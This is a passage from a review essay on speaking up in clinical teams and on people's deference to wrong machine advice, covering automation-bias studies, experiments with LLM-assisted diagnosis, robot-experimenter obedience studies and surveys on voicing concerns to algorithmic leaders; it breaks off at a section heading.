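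Each hospital spent about two months preparing, and its surgical staff then attended a day of training together. They learned to challenge each other when they saw a risk and to hold checklist-guided briefings before operations and debriefings after them. Trainers then coached them by telephone for a year.

At the 74 trained hospitals, the death rate fell by 18 percent, from 17 to 14 per 1,000 operations a year after adjustment for how ill the patients were. At the 34 hospitals not yet trained, it fell by 7 percent, from 15 to 14. When Neily and colleagues matched trained hospitals with similar untrained ones, the decline was about 50 percent steeper with training, with a plausible range from 10 percent steeper to about twice as steep. Death rates also fell further at hospitals that had been in the programme longer, by about one death per 2,000 operations for each additional three months.

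The last result is encouraging because an ineffective programme should not appear to work better the longer it runs. But the hospitals were not randomly assigned to training, and both groups finished with the same death rate. The trained hospitals had started with a higher rate, so they had more room to improve, and an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more normal one with or without training. Matching only partly corrects for this.

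Even if the programme caused the whole decline, the challenge training may have contributed little. A team can discover during a briefing that nobody has ordered blood, or remember an antibiotic because it is on a checklist, without anyone having to contradict a surgeon. These tools help people notice problems and make it routine to mention them, so speaking up takes less courage. But the checklists may equally have worked only because nurses had learned to insist on them. To separate these effects, researchers would need to give some hospitals the briefings and checklists alone and others the same tools plus challenge training, and then count deaths and challenges in each group.

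### What the reviews add

O'Donovan and McAuliffe found only 14 interventions in healthcare, published between 1999 and 2018, that aimed to improve psychological safety or speaking up. Results were mixed, and few studies used objective measures. After one course, 78 percent of participants believed they were better able to question people in authority, but this does not show that they went on to do so. In another intervention, interns watched videos of senior doctors recalling times when they had struggled to be assertive as interns. The interns' speaking behaviour did not improve significantly in exercises with actors playing patients. In a third study, trained staff asked more questions and were more assertive in a simulated resuscitation than an untrained group.

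Counts of real events can be as hard to interpret as questionnaires. The hospital where 78 percent felt more able to speak also recorded a marked fall in the near misses and serious events that required a formal investigation. Elsewhere, the number of reported concerns about unprofessional behaviour rose over the three years after a course. O'Donovan and McAuliffe reasonably treat both changes as signs of success, but the fall in recorded near misses could also mean that staff had stopped reporting them, and the rise in concerns could mean that behaviour had got worse.

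Reviews of speak-up training for nurses differ in emphasis. Chen, Wu and Kang (2023), in *Assertive communication training for nurses to speak up*, combined 11 studies and found that training improved nurses' behaviour but not their attitudes or confidence. Structured courses with enough time and several teaching methods worked best. An earlier review by Lee, De Gagne and colleagues (2022), *Effectiveness of speak-up training programs for clinical nurses*, found only limited evidence that such training changes behaviour or makes patients safer. A sceptic would expect nearly the opposite of Chen's result, with nurses giving the right answers on a questionnaire but behaving as before. Perhaps most nurses already believed that they should speak up, so training could do little to change their attitudes but could show them how to do it.

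Jones, Blake and colleagues (2021), in *Interventions promoting employee "speaking-up" within healthcare workplaces*, examined 34 studies and attributed the interventions' success or failure mainly to relationships between ranks and professions, and to psychological safety. They concluded that no single intervention suits every workplace. A course may work in a department where consultants already welcome questions but fail in one where they don't.

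Recent publications have not changed the evidence much. *Simulation-Based Training for Nursing Students to Improve Patient Safety* (2026) links simulation to better communication, teamwork, and recognition and reporting of incidents, but its evidence comes from students. Guraya, Ennab and colleagues (2026) examined several earlier reviews in *‘If You Don't Speak Up, It Will Eat You Up’* and described the gains from speaking-up programmes as modest, uneven and hard to sustain.

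Guraya and colleagues think the problem is treating speaking up as a single behaviour that anyone can learn, like washing hands. The 17 health professionals they interviewed in Dubai described judging when to speak, through whom and at what risk. Some preferred to go through a trusted intermediary, which would be a failure under a protocol built on direct challenge. Residents in particular described raising concerns as a threat to their professional survival. These interviews can't show that training doesn't work, but they suggest that a script might go unused because a resident who knows exactly what to say may still decide, perhaps correctly, that saying it is too risky.

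Practice can also mislead trainees about how seniors respond. In *Speaking Up Against Hierarchy*, 83 nursing students each took part in a simulation in which a senior nurse gave wrong information about where to place an injection. The students had to challenge her twice, and she corrected the error after the second challenge. This is a sensible way to teach beginners the two-challenge rule, but it doesn't prepare them for a senior who carries on after both challenges, as the actor in Violato's simulation did.

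### Training the person who hears the concern

Most of these courses train the person with less power, but *Identification of the barriers and enablers for receiving a speaking up message* (2023) recommends training speakers and recipients equally. The recommendation comes from debriefings after a simulation in which staff from several professions handled a patient's discharge. The behaviour of both the speaker and the recipient affected whether the message got through. Recipients needed to listen to understand, instead of preparing a reply or rushing to fix the problem, and to manage their own emotions while being questioned. The debriefings identified what recipients found difficult, but did not test whether training makes them better at it.

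There is some evidence that visible support from senior staff helps people speak up. O'Donovan and McAuliffe describe a programme in which nurses watched videos of senior staff saying that they expected nurses to speak up and would support them. The nurses then discussed what stopped them and wrote action plans. Their scores on a survey of speaking up improved, but a comparison group's did not. The discussions and plans may account for some of the improvement, and the senior staff had only promised to listen. The surgical trial by Barzallo Salazar and colleagues is stronger evidence that a surgeon's encouragement matters, but the surgeon followed a script, so the trial could not show whether surgeons can learn to be encouraging and keep doing it.

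*Antecedents of Workplace Psychological Safety in Public Safety and Frontline Healthcare* (2025) reports that TeamGAINS, a structured debriefing method that asks leaders to draw everyone in, made participants in healthcare simulations feel safer. O'Donovan and McAuliffe summarise a study of simulated emergencies in which anaesthesia teams felt less safe when the leader of the debriefing made negative judgements and, more surprisingly, when the leader balanced advocacy with inquiry in the first ten minutes. Trainers recommend the same polite formula to juniors as a careful way to challenge a superior, for example "I was worried about the dose, what were you thinking?" When the person in charge says this so soon after the event, it may sound like the start of a reprimand.

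## Experiments on wrong machine advice

Challenge protocols give people words to express doubts they already have. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied whether people doubt software at all when it is wrong. They give participants a machine that is usually right and make it fail at chosen moments.

An *error of omission* is missing something because the machine did not flag it. An *error of commission* is following a wrong machine output, either without checking it or despite evidence against it. Experimenters test for omission errors by keeping the machine silent when something needs a response, and for commission errors by having it recommend the wrong action when better information is within the participant's reach. Some recent medical studies instead use a real AI system's own mistakes, which are more realistic but harder to control.

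### Twelve failures in a hundred events

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA from about 1998, describes a desktop flight simulation. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, and pressed buttons when their aircraft passed a point on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. Skitka told them that the aid could miss events and give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always accurate.

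The aid failed on 12 of the 100 events. On six it gave no announcement, and students with the aid missed an average of 2.4 of these six, compared with 0.2 for students who had never had one. On the other six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.9 of these instructions, and only one student followed none of them. Students could have ignored the aid without offending anyone, and the correct reading was on the same screen.

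Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 events, compared with 84 for those without it. They underestimated its accuracy, guessing on average that 82 percent of its instructions were right, when the true figure was 94 percent. Those who said the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to follow more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). Those who thought it gave wrong instructions more often tended to follow fewer, but this may only mean that students who caught its mistakes knew how many there were.

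### A second person, a reminder and accountability

In another experiment, Skitka tested remedies that resemble parts of CRM. Forty-eight students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs, with the roles of pilot and co-pilot assigned at random. Both members of a pair had to watch the display, but only the pilot could press the buttons, so a co-pilot who saw a mistake had to say so. The co-pilot also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for radio and navigation duties.

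The instructions to the students also varied. One group heard that they could check the aid's instructions, and a second heard that they must. A third group heard that they must check and also learned about the two kinds of error that people make with automated aids. For half of the crews, the word "Verify" appeared with every instruction from the aid.

| Remedy | Effect on missed events | Effect on following wrong instructions |
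|---|---|---|
| A second crew member | None detected | None detected |
| Being told to verify | None detected | None detected |
| "Verify" on the display | None detected | None detected |
| Training about both kinds of error | None detected | 2.6 of 6 followed, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training |

The result for pairs is surprising. Across the experiment, crews missed about 31 percent of the events the aid failed to announce. If two people watching independently each missed that many, both would miss the same event only about 10 percent of the time. An improvement that large would probably have shown up with 48 crews of each kind, although a smaller one could have gone undetected.

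So the co-pilots were probably not an independent check. They may have been busy with their arithmetic, or left the monitoring to the pilot, as people often make less effort when they share a task. They were also relying on the same aid. In Rank and Jacobson's telephone experiment, by contrast, a nurse could consult a colleague who was new to the doctor's order, and that may be a large part of what makes a colleague useful.

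Fear of the pilot is an unlikely explanation, because the pilot was another student who got the role by chance. But Skitka scored the button presses and not the conversation, so some co-pilots may have noticed a mistake and kept quiet out of fear.

Training students about the errors cut the number of wrong instructions they followed by about a third, but did not reduce the number of events they missed. A trained person can check a wrong instruction when it appears, but has no comparable moment to check when the aid leaves out an event. The NTSB made a similar point about first officers waiting for a captain to abandon an approach. A parallel study with professional pilots also found both kinds of error in two-person crews, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

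Making people answerable for their decisions has had mixed results. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) reports a simulator study in which imposing accountability on airline pilots made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. However, the researchers looked for this pattern only afterwards, and it may be that careful pilots are the ones who feel accountable.

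### Failing to look

Someone who follows a computer's wrong instruction may not have looked at the gauges, or may have looked and believed the computer instead. To find out which was more likely, Skitka wrote scenarios that showed people both sources. In one, 70 students imagined flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in the first engine, while the gauges showed that the second engine was failing. Each student made 18 choices about which engine to shut down, with the stated reliability of the computer and the gauges set at 50, 80 or 90 percent.

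The students generally followed whichever source was more reliable, and showed no overall preference for the computer. Scenarios about a car and a nuclear power plant gave the same result. Skitka concluded that students in the flying simulation had followed wrong instructions mainly because they did not look at the gauges. If so, designers could address the problem by making gauges more prominent, which is easier than changing what people believe about computers.

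The evidence for this is indirect because the students read two percentages off a page without also having to track a target with a joystick. Both sources in the scenarios were also instruments, so the students' choices provide little evidence about how people weigh a computer against their own judgement.

The car and power plant scenarios also showed a preference for action. Students tended to follow whichever source recommended shutting down the reactor, the computer or the gauges, often regardless of which was more reliable. Most alerts call for action, so some apparent deference to machines may be a reluctance to do nothing when something could be wrong. A nurse with a sepsis alert is in much the same position, since treatment that proves unnecessary is usually easier to defend than treatment that came too late.

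### Doctors with a wrong diagnosis on the screen

Recent studies have mostly tested doctors. A 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions right, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 80 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 percent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 percent.

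*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial that used written advice. The 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on large language models (software, such as ChatGPT, that generates fluent text), including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the six patients.

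Doctors given error-free suggestions put the right diagnosis first in 91 percent of cases, compared with 76 percent for those whose suggestions included errors. The 76 percent includes three patients for whom the advice was sound. If accuracy fell only for the other three, it was about 62 percent for them. The doctors were free to ignore the suggestions, and only about 70 percent consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The effect on those who read a wrong suggestion may therefore have been larger.

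The training did not make these doctors immune to flawed advice. The trial can't show whether it helped at all, because every participant had taken it. It also can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none, because no group worked without AI. Another 2026 review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were unaided. The review also reports that right advice multiplied the probability of a correct decision by ten. This presumably refers to the odds, since a probability above 10 percent can't rise tenfold.

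In the most informative of the recent designs, doctors answer before they see the machine's answer. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries 16 exam-style questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer, with citations to guidelines, textbooks and case reports, and could change their own. The assistant's errors occurred naturally.

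Overall accuracy rose from 71 to 83 percent, so the assistant did far more good than harm. The published counts can also be used to calculate accuracy separately for the questions the assistant got right and those it got wrong. The table shows these figures alongside those from the other two experiments.

| Experiment | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | – | 80–82% | 20–46% |
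| Six written cases | – | 91% | 76% (half of the advice wrong) |
| Skin questions the AI got right | 73% | 90% | – |
| Skin questions the AI got wrong | 52% | – | 34% |

The low starting figure in the last row shows that the questions the assistant got wrong were also hard for people. Outside experiments, a human check is least useful when the cases that are hard for software are also hard for people. Researchers who plant errors may miss this problem if they choose cases that doctors would otherwise get right.

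### When explanations persuade

Chanda and colleagues asked the physicians whether each citation supported the assistant's answer, regardless of whether they thought the answer was correct. In 48 decisions, a physician had the right answer and the assistant had a wrong one. The physician kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 decisions where they saw no support in the citations, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one citation seemed supportive.

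The supportive citations were not assigned at random, so they may not have caused the difference. A physician who has begun to doubt their own answer may be more inclined to judge a citation supportive, whatever the instructions say. Still, unlike Skitka's students, the physicians looked at the evidence, and it misled many of them.

A reasoned explanation could have the opposite effect by exposing a mistake. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, by then an old model: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis. The step-by-step argument raised accuracy by 12 percentage points compared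 with working without AI. The other two had no clear effect.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that seeing GPT-4's reasoning helped radiologists spot and correct its errors, but their figures for wrong diagnoses give this little support. Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 about 30 percent of the time when they saw its step-by-step reasoning and 25 to 31 percent of the time when they saw only its diagnosis. With the ranked list, they did so 63 to 80 percent of the time. GPT-4 was slightly more accurate when it reasoned step by step, which may explain part of the benefit.

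These percentages are also based on few cases, because GPT-4 got only four to seven of the 20 wrong, depending on the format. A match does not prove that a radiologist followed the machine, since people sometimes make the same mistake unaided.

### How often a wrong output does harm

Wrong advice can sharply reduce accuracy but cause very little harm overall if it is rare. In the randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists made 5,264 AI-assisted observations, and only 12 (0.2 percent) met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI output. But the AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 observations, so the rate of harm when it was wrong was 10 percent, which is low compared with other studies of this kind but not negligible.

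*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports less favourable results. Medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, saw an AI's estimate and could then revise their own. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7 percent, wrong AI advice led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the figure was above 25 percent. In 29, correct advice led them to fix a mistake. Many of the 560 assessments involved no wrong advice, so the rate of harmful changes among those that did must be higher than 7 percent. Time pressure did not make harmful changes more common, but it was associated with larger errors when they occurred.

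Because 30 percent of the later suggestions in the mammogram experiment were wrong, its results are a poor guide to how many patients a good system would harm. They are more useful for judging what happens to a patient when the suggestion is wrong.

### Aversion and appreciation

Other researchers have worried that people trust machines too little. In 2015 Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named this *algorithm aversion*. Their participants chose whether to stake a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's, often their own. People who had first watched the model work, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less willing to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform the human.

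Logg, Minson and Moore described the opposite tendency in 2019 and called it *algorithm appreciation*. Participants estimated a quantity, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received a number as advice and could revise their estimate. They moved further towards the number when told it came from an algorithm than when told it came from other people.

The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg's participants gave weight to an algorithm they had not seen fail, while Dietvorst's turned against one after seeing its errors. The alternatives to the algorithm also differed, and a person can prefer an algorithm's estimate to a stranger's but still prefer their own to the algorithm's. Later work has found that people trust algorithms more on matters that seem objective and measurable than on matters of taste. Dietvorst and colleagues also found in 2018 that people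 were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

Aversion and automation bias can occur in the same person. Skitka's students underrated their aid and still followed most of its wrong instructions, because people can have a low opinion of a machine without knowing when it is wrong. The aversion Dietvorst found also depends on seeing the errors. In a hospital, nobody may learn for months, or ever, that a score was wrong, so an unreliable score could keep its reputation for a long time. Someone who sees a striking failure may start to reject good advice too.

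### The belief that machines are objective

One common explanation for deference is the *machine heuristic*, a term from the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar. It is a mental shortcut in which people assume that machines are objective, accurate and unbiased, and so trust an output more because a machine produced it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise states that people follow wrong advice partly because they believe the system's judgement is better than their own, and partly because they overlook signs of an error.

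The experiments give the heuristic some support. Logg's participants responded differently to the same number when its label changed. In the flying simulation, students who believed that the aid made their responses more accurate followed more of its wrong instructions, with a correlation of 0.59, but that belief was partly correct because the aid did improve overall performance. Following wrong instructions correlated slightly more strongly with off-loading responsibility to the aid, which a person can do without thinking the aid is objective.

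A general belief about machines also can't explain why people follow the same machine's advice at some times and not others. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, radiologists matched GPT-4's wrong diagnoses more than twice as often when it gave a ranked list as when it gave a single answer. The physicians in the dermatology study nearly always resisted wrong answers whose citations looked irrelevant. If they had relied mainly on the idea that machines are objective, the citations should have mattered much less.

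The heuristic probably makes people more willing to accept an output, but their acceptance also depends heavily on what the output says and how much effort it takes to check. Logg's comparison used anonymous people as the human source, so separate experiments are needed to test whether a machine is more persuasive than a senior colleague.

### Being seen to follow the machine

Almog (2025), in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, tested whether people use AI differently when someone else will see how they use it. In an online experiment, 220 Americans sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. After each choice they saw an AI's recommendation and could switch to it. They knew the AI was right 85 percent of the time. Their own first answers were right only 47 percent of the time.

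Each participant earned a five-dollar bonus if their final answer in one randomly chosen round was correct. Everyone then had to join a short video call to hear whether they had won. Almog told a randomly chosen half that the caller would also review how often they had switched to the AI's answer and compare this with the average. The review did not affect their pay, and the caller was a stranger they had no reason to expect to meet again.

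| | Ordinary call | Call with a review of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's answer when it differed | 79% | 72% |
| Final answers correct | 80.9% | 78.2% |
| Felt uncomfortable about the call | 27 of 110 | 42 of 110 |

People who expected a review used the AI less and did worse. By Almog's rough calculation, the answers they kept instead of switching to the AI's were right only about a quarter of the time. They spent no longer on their decisions and their first answers were no better, so extra effort doesn't explain the change. In an exploratory analysis, the effect was concentrated among participants who were not white, but the subgroups were small and a new study would be needed to confirm the result.

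This is normative influence in Deutsch and Gerard's sense, and it came from the person on the call. Participants apparently worried that following the AI would look lazy or unskilled, although Almog did not ask them directly. They may also have guessed that a researcher who counted switches disapproved of switching. Almog accepts this possibility, because the experiment was partly meant to make participants guess what an observer thinks.

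Participants in this experiment were under pressure not to follow the machine, and they did worse at the task as a result because the machine was much better at it than they were. Almog points out that image concerns could also push people to follow recommendations, since someone who rarely does may look resistant to new technology. A nurse whose manager reviews every departure from a sepsis alert would presumably feel that pressure to comply, but the experiment did not create it. The experiment also did not test whether people speak up, because participants could reject a recommendation with a click and did not have to persuade anyone.

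### Errors missed and answers abandoned

Most of these studies record only a final decision, which can't separate a doctor who missed an error from one who suspected it and gave way. The first answers that Chanda and colleagues collected go some way towards doing so. Their counts imply that the assistant was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and that these turned out as follows:

| Physician's first answer | Final answer | Decisions |
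|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 |
| Right | Wrong | 17 |
| Right | Right | 31 |

The physicians ended up with a wrong answer in 61 of these decisions. In 44 of those, they had no correct answer of their own. The assistant did not cause those mistakes, but the physicians did not prevent them either. In the other 17, they had the right answer but gave it up.

Of the five steps from an error to its correction, people failed to notice the error more than twice as often as they failed to trust their doubt. This division is rough, because some of the 44 may have suspected that the assistant was wrong without knowing the right answer, and some of the 17 may have guessed correctly the first time and had little confidence in their answer. A study of rare blood diseases, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, hints at the first possibility. Doctors gave a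 language model's biased answers poorer ratings, but their own answers often stayed the same or got worse after reading them. The estimates are too imprecise to show how common this was.

The flying simulation also suggests that noticing is the weakest step. Students with the aid missed events that students without it almost never missed, and the scenarios suggest that students followed the aid's wrong instructions because they had not looked at the gauges. Only Skitka's participants who worked in pairs had a colleague to tell, and nobody counted what they said to each other.

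The order of events affects which step seems to fail. Chanda's physicians committed themselves before they saw the advice, much like Deutsch and Gerard's students who wrote down their own answers first. In many workplaces the score or alert comes first. Almog cites work by Serra-Garcia and Gneezy showing that people adopt algorithmic advice more when they receive it before forming a view. Someone who never forms a view has no doubt to abandon, so an error that would have been classed as noticed and then accepted is classed as unnoticed.

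Trusting one's own doubt is also harder when the machine is usually better than the person. *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* (Marwaha, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that an algorithm can improve on physicians only by disagreeing with them, and that physicians do not know what to do with an output that conflicts with their own judgement. In 219 of the dermatology decisions, exactly one of the two was right before the physician saw the advice. The assistant was right in 171 of these and the physician in 48. A physician who copied every answer from the assistant would have scored about 87 percent, whereas the physicians scored 83 percent by using their judgement. To beat 87 percent, they had to recognise the 48 cases in which they were right, and in nearly half of those at least one citation seemed to them to support the wrong answer.

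## Experiments comparing machine and human authority

The physicians in the dermatology study could reject the AI assistant's answer at no risk to themselves, because it only gave advice. In Wachter's terms, it was at most "an authority", with no power to give orders. Other researchers have put a machine "in authority", as an experimenter telling people to continue or a manager deciding their pay, and compared it with a person in the same role. Some measured whether people obeyed, and others whether they objected.

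### Renaming files for a robot

In the 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram found that many volunteers would give a stranger what they took to be dangerous electric shocks if an experimenter kept telling them to go on. *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) replaced the shocks with a tedious task. Volunteers at the University of Manitoba changed file extensions from .jpg to .png for up to 80 minutes, supposedly to supply data for a machine learning system. The researchers told them three times that they could stop whenever they felt they had done enough.

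*Can robots be managers, too?* (World Economic Forum, 2014), written by two of the researchers, describes the experiment. Half of the volunteers had a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat as the experimenter, and the other half had a Nao, a humanoid robot 58 centimetres tall with a child-like voice. If a volunteer tried to stop, the experimenter replied with up to four prompts, beginning with "Please continue. We need more data" and ending with "The experiment requires that you continue." Of the volunteers with the actor, 86 percent continued to the end, compared with 46 percent of those with the robot.

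The researchers had expected people to ignore the robot, but many argued with it, offered compromises, or pointed out that they were free to leave. When the robot announced a set of 5,000 files, one volunteer answered "Pass. Next task," according to CTV News. These volunteers had little trouble speaking up, but many then went back to work. Some who continued said afterwards that they had thought the robot might be broken.

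IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss* explains that an operator in the next room controlled the robot, using some prepared replies and improvising others when volunteers argued with it. The researchers covered the delays by warning volunteers that the robot needed time to think. The volunteers believed they were dealing with a machine, but unlike a fixed score, it could respond to what they said.

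### The people behind the robot

The 46 percent figure may partly reflect the university's authority. Researchers had recruited the volunteers, explained the task, and told them they were helping the engineering department test its new robot. Volunteers who kept renaming files may have been trying to please the researchers rather than the robot. Cormier's team considered this possibility, suggesting in a passage quoted by IEEE Spectrum that people may transfer the robot's authority to a human.

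*Authoritative Robots*, a paper on how robots come to have authority, states that in experiments like this one, people must first be told that the robot is a legitimate experimenter or see a connection between it and a human authority. The sepsis alert in Nevada similarly had force because a hospital had written a protocol around it.

The Manitoba team's later experiments fit this account. *Please continue, we need more data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) compared several kinds of robot, including a disc-shaped one and a computer server with lights. About half of the volunteers obeyed, and the researchers found no effect of the robot's body or of how autonomous it seemed. Volunteers obeyed the server about as often as the humanoid. If people had obeyed the small humanoid because it was charming or lifelike, more of them should have refused the server. However, the groups may have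 been too small to reveal a moderate difference, and no group received the same prompts as plain text on a screen, so the experiments do not show how much a robot of any kind added.

Agrawal and Williams ran a field study, *Would You Obey an Aggressive Robot*, with no experimenter in view. A robot acting as a guard at the exit of a building told people what to do. About 60 percent complied, although nobody had told them that the robot had any right to give instructions. They could still reasonably have supposed that whoever ran the building had put it there. Those who complied rated the robot as less aggressive than the others did, so intimidation is an unlikely explanation.

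### Shocks, slow work and unethical instructions

*Obedience to robot. Humanoid robot as an experimenter in Milgram paradigm* (Grzyb, Maj and Doliński, 2023) reports a Polish version of Milgram's shock experiment. Either a professor or a robot told volunteers to give shocks to somebody in the next room, though nobody received one. The apparatus had only ten buttons, up to a supposed 150 volts, the most that research ethics now allows, according to Science in Poland. In both conditions, 90 percent of the volunteers pressed all ten.

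In *Comparing obedience and efficiency in tedious task performance*, Maj, Grzyb and colleagues (2025) repeated the file-renaming task with Pepper, a larger humanoid robot. The gap between human and robot was in the same direction as in Manitoba, but much smaller.

| Experiment | What the experimenter demanded | Obeyed a human | Obeyed a robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cormier, 2013 | Renaming files | 86% | 46% |
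| Grzyb, 2023 | Giving shocks | 90% | 90% |
| Maj, 2025 | Renaming files | 75% | 63% |

The equal figures for the shocks don't establish that a robot has as much authority as a professor. With only 20 people in each condition, the study could easily have missed a true difference of about 20 percentage points in either direction. An earlier Polish replication with a human experimenter, described in The Psychologist, also found 90 percent obedience. When nearly everyone obeys, the obedience rate can't show much about whether a robot or a professor has more authority.

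The tasks also call for different kinds of obedience. Pressing ten buttons is quick, and a volunteer can trust the university not to let anyone come to harm, whether a professor or a robot is in the room. Renaming files takes more than an hour of effort, and the main deterrent to leaving is the awkwardness of disappointing the person opposite. A robot would reduce that awkwardness but not volunteers' trust in the university. This would explain why the human had an advantage only in the boring task, but none of the experiments tested this.

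Physical presence itself seems to affect obedience. In a later experiment with four groups of 40 people, Dolinski found that volunteers obeyed more when the experimenter was in the room and less when the person receiving the shocks was there. Because a robot has a physical body, results from robots may overstate the pressure that a score on a screen can exert. However, Hofling's nurses obeyed a voice on the telephone, in a hospital where doctors' orders already carried weight.

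Maj's volunteers also did less work for the robot, renaming an average of 224 files compared with 355 for the human supervisor, according to SWPS University, where the researchers work. More people quit under the robot, but those who stayed must also have slowed down. Even if everyone who quit had renamed nothing, the higher rate of quitting would have lowered the average by only about 16 percent, and the average was 37 percent lower.

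The university also reports an average of 82 seconds per file with the robot and 23 seconds with the human. The 82-second average can't describe a typical volunteer, because 224 files at that speed would take more than five hours. The researchers may have averaged each person's own speed, so that a few people who had almost stopped working raised the figure a great deal. The file counts are a safer measure, and they suggest that some people obeyed the robot by staying in their seats but didn't try very hard, which a yes-or-no measure of obedience misses.

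People seem to resist a machine more than a human when the instruction is unethical. *Voice to algorithmic leader instead of human leaders*, a preprint by Wang, Sun and colleagues on speaking up to algorithms, reports that Lanz and colleagues (2024) found employees less likely to follow unethical instructions from an AI supervisor than from a human one. The result seems to conflict with the shock experiment, but participants there had a professor nearby to vouch for the procedure, unlike an employee asked to treat someone unfairly.

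Giving a machine a higher rank may even make it less persuasive. The University of Toronto's *If robots need to persuade humans, they shouldn't resemble authority figures* describes an experiment in which people found the robot Pepper less persuasive when researchers presented it as an authority than when they presented it as a helpful peer. Machines often obtained a good deal of obedience in these comparisons, but never more than a person did.

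These experiments provide evidence about following orders, which is only part of what happens when a nurse acts on a score. The robots told volunteers to continue and made no factual claims for them to check. The volunteers knew what they were doing and mostly wanted to stop. Their obedience therefore resembles the normative influence that Deutsch and Gerard thought a machine could exert only indirectly. It tells us little about a clinician who believes a wrong score and has no wish to object.

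### Telling an algorithm that its plan is bad

Wang and colleagues tested whether people would rather criticise a machine boss than a human one. They expected that people would, because an algorithm has no pride to injure and is unlikely to label someone a complainer. Participants recruited through a Chinese research website read about a job and rated their willingness to speak up from 1 to 9.

In one scenario, the reader works in an electronics factory. The reader's superior is either an AI system called Leaoid or a team leader called Chen Ming, and controls tasks, appraisals and pay. The superior asks whether the staff are dissatisfied with anything. The reader thinks a work process the superior designed is unclear and slows the workshop down, but hesitates to say so.

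| Experiment and situation | Participants | Willingness with an algorithmic leader | Willingness with a human leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Factory, driving and sales jobs | 186 | 7.13 | 6.70 |
| 2: Unfair division of work | 99 | 7.15 | 6.26 |
| 2: Conflict within the team | 99 | 6.96 | 6.63 |
| 3: Investment plan with a flaw | 453 | 7.26 | 6.96 |

The gap in the first experiment was about a third of a standard deviation, so the two groups' responses overlapped heavily. Most people said they would speak up to either leader.

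The descriptions of the leaders could account for part of the gap. In the factory scenario, Leaoid was described as having run for three years and being good at reasoning and communication, while Chen Ming was described only as having three years of experience. Readers may have preferred to talk to a leader who was good at communicating, whether human or not. In the third experiment, Wang and colleagues gave both leaders the same skills, and the gap shrank to 0.30 points but remained statistically significant. The task had also changed, so the matched descriptions may not fully explain the drop.

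The second experiment compared what the researchers call a cognitive task, dividing up work, with an emotional one, settling a conflict between colleagues. People were clearly more willing to speak up to the algorithm about the division of work. For the conflict, the difference could have been due to chance once the researchers had adjusted for factors such as trust in AI. They suggest that people see little point in advising a machine on feelings. This is plausible, and it would mean that willingness to speak up depends both on whether people feel safe and on whether they expect the machine to use what they say.

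About 14 percent of participants in that experiment answered wrongly when asked whether their leader was human. These participants stayed in the analysis, which would tend to make any real difference look smaller.

In the third experiment, people also rated the algorithmic leader as fairer (7.53 against 7.05) and felt psychologically safer with it (7.11 against 6.59). Wang and colleagues propose that the machine heuristic leads people to expect fair treatment, which makes them feel safe and so more willing to speak. Their statistical model is consistent with that order. But participants gave all three ratings in one sitting, much as Edmondson's furniture workers did, and liking Leaoid in general would have raised all three.

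The scenarios also make speaking up unusually easy. In each, the leader has just asked for comments, and the surgical trial by Barzallo Salazar and colleagues suggests how much an invitation can matter. The reader has an improvement to offer and time to consider it, and can assume that the leader might change the plan. Few scores or alerts come with a request for comments. Wang and colleagues note that other research has found that employees feel less safe under algorithmic management, and they suggest this is because those employees were only receiving commands. If so, the benefit applies to systems that invite objections and can act on them, and it may disappear when a system can't do so.

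The researchers also measured only what people said they would do. The Manitoba volunteers provide some evidence about behaviour, since they argued freely with the robot. But none of these experiments counted how often people actually object when a machine makes a mistake and when a person makes the same one.

### Using a ventilator to contradict a colleague

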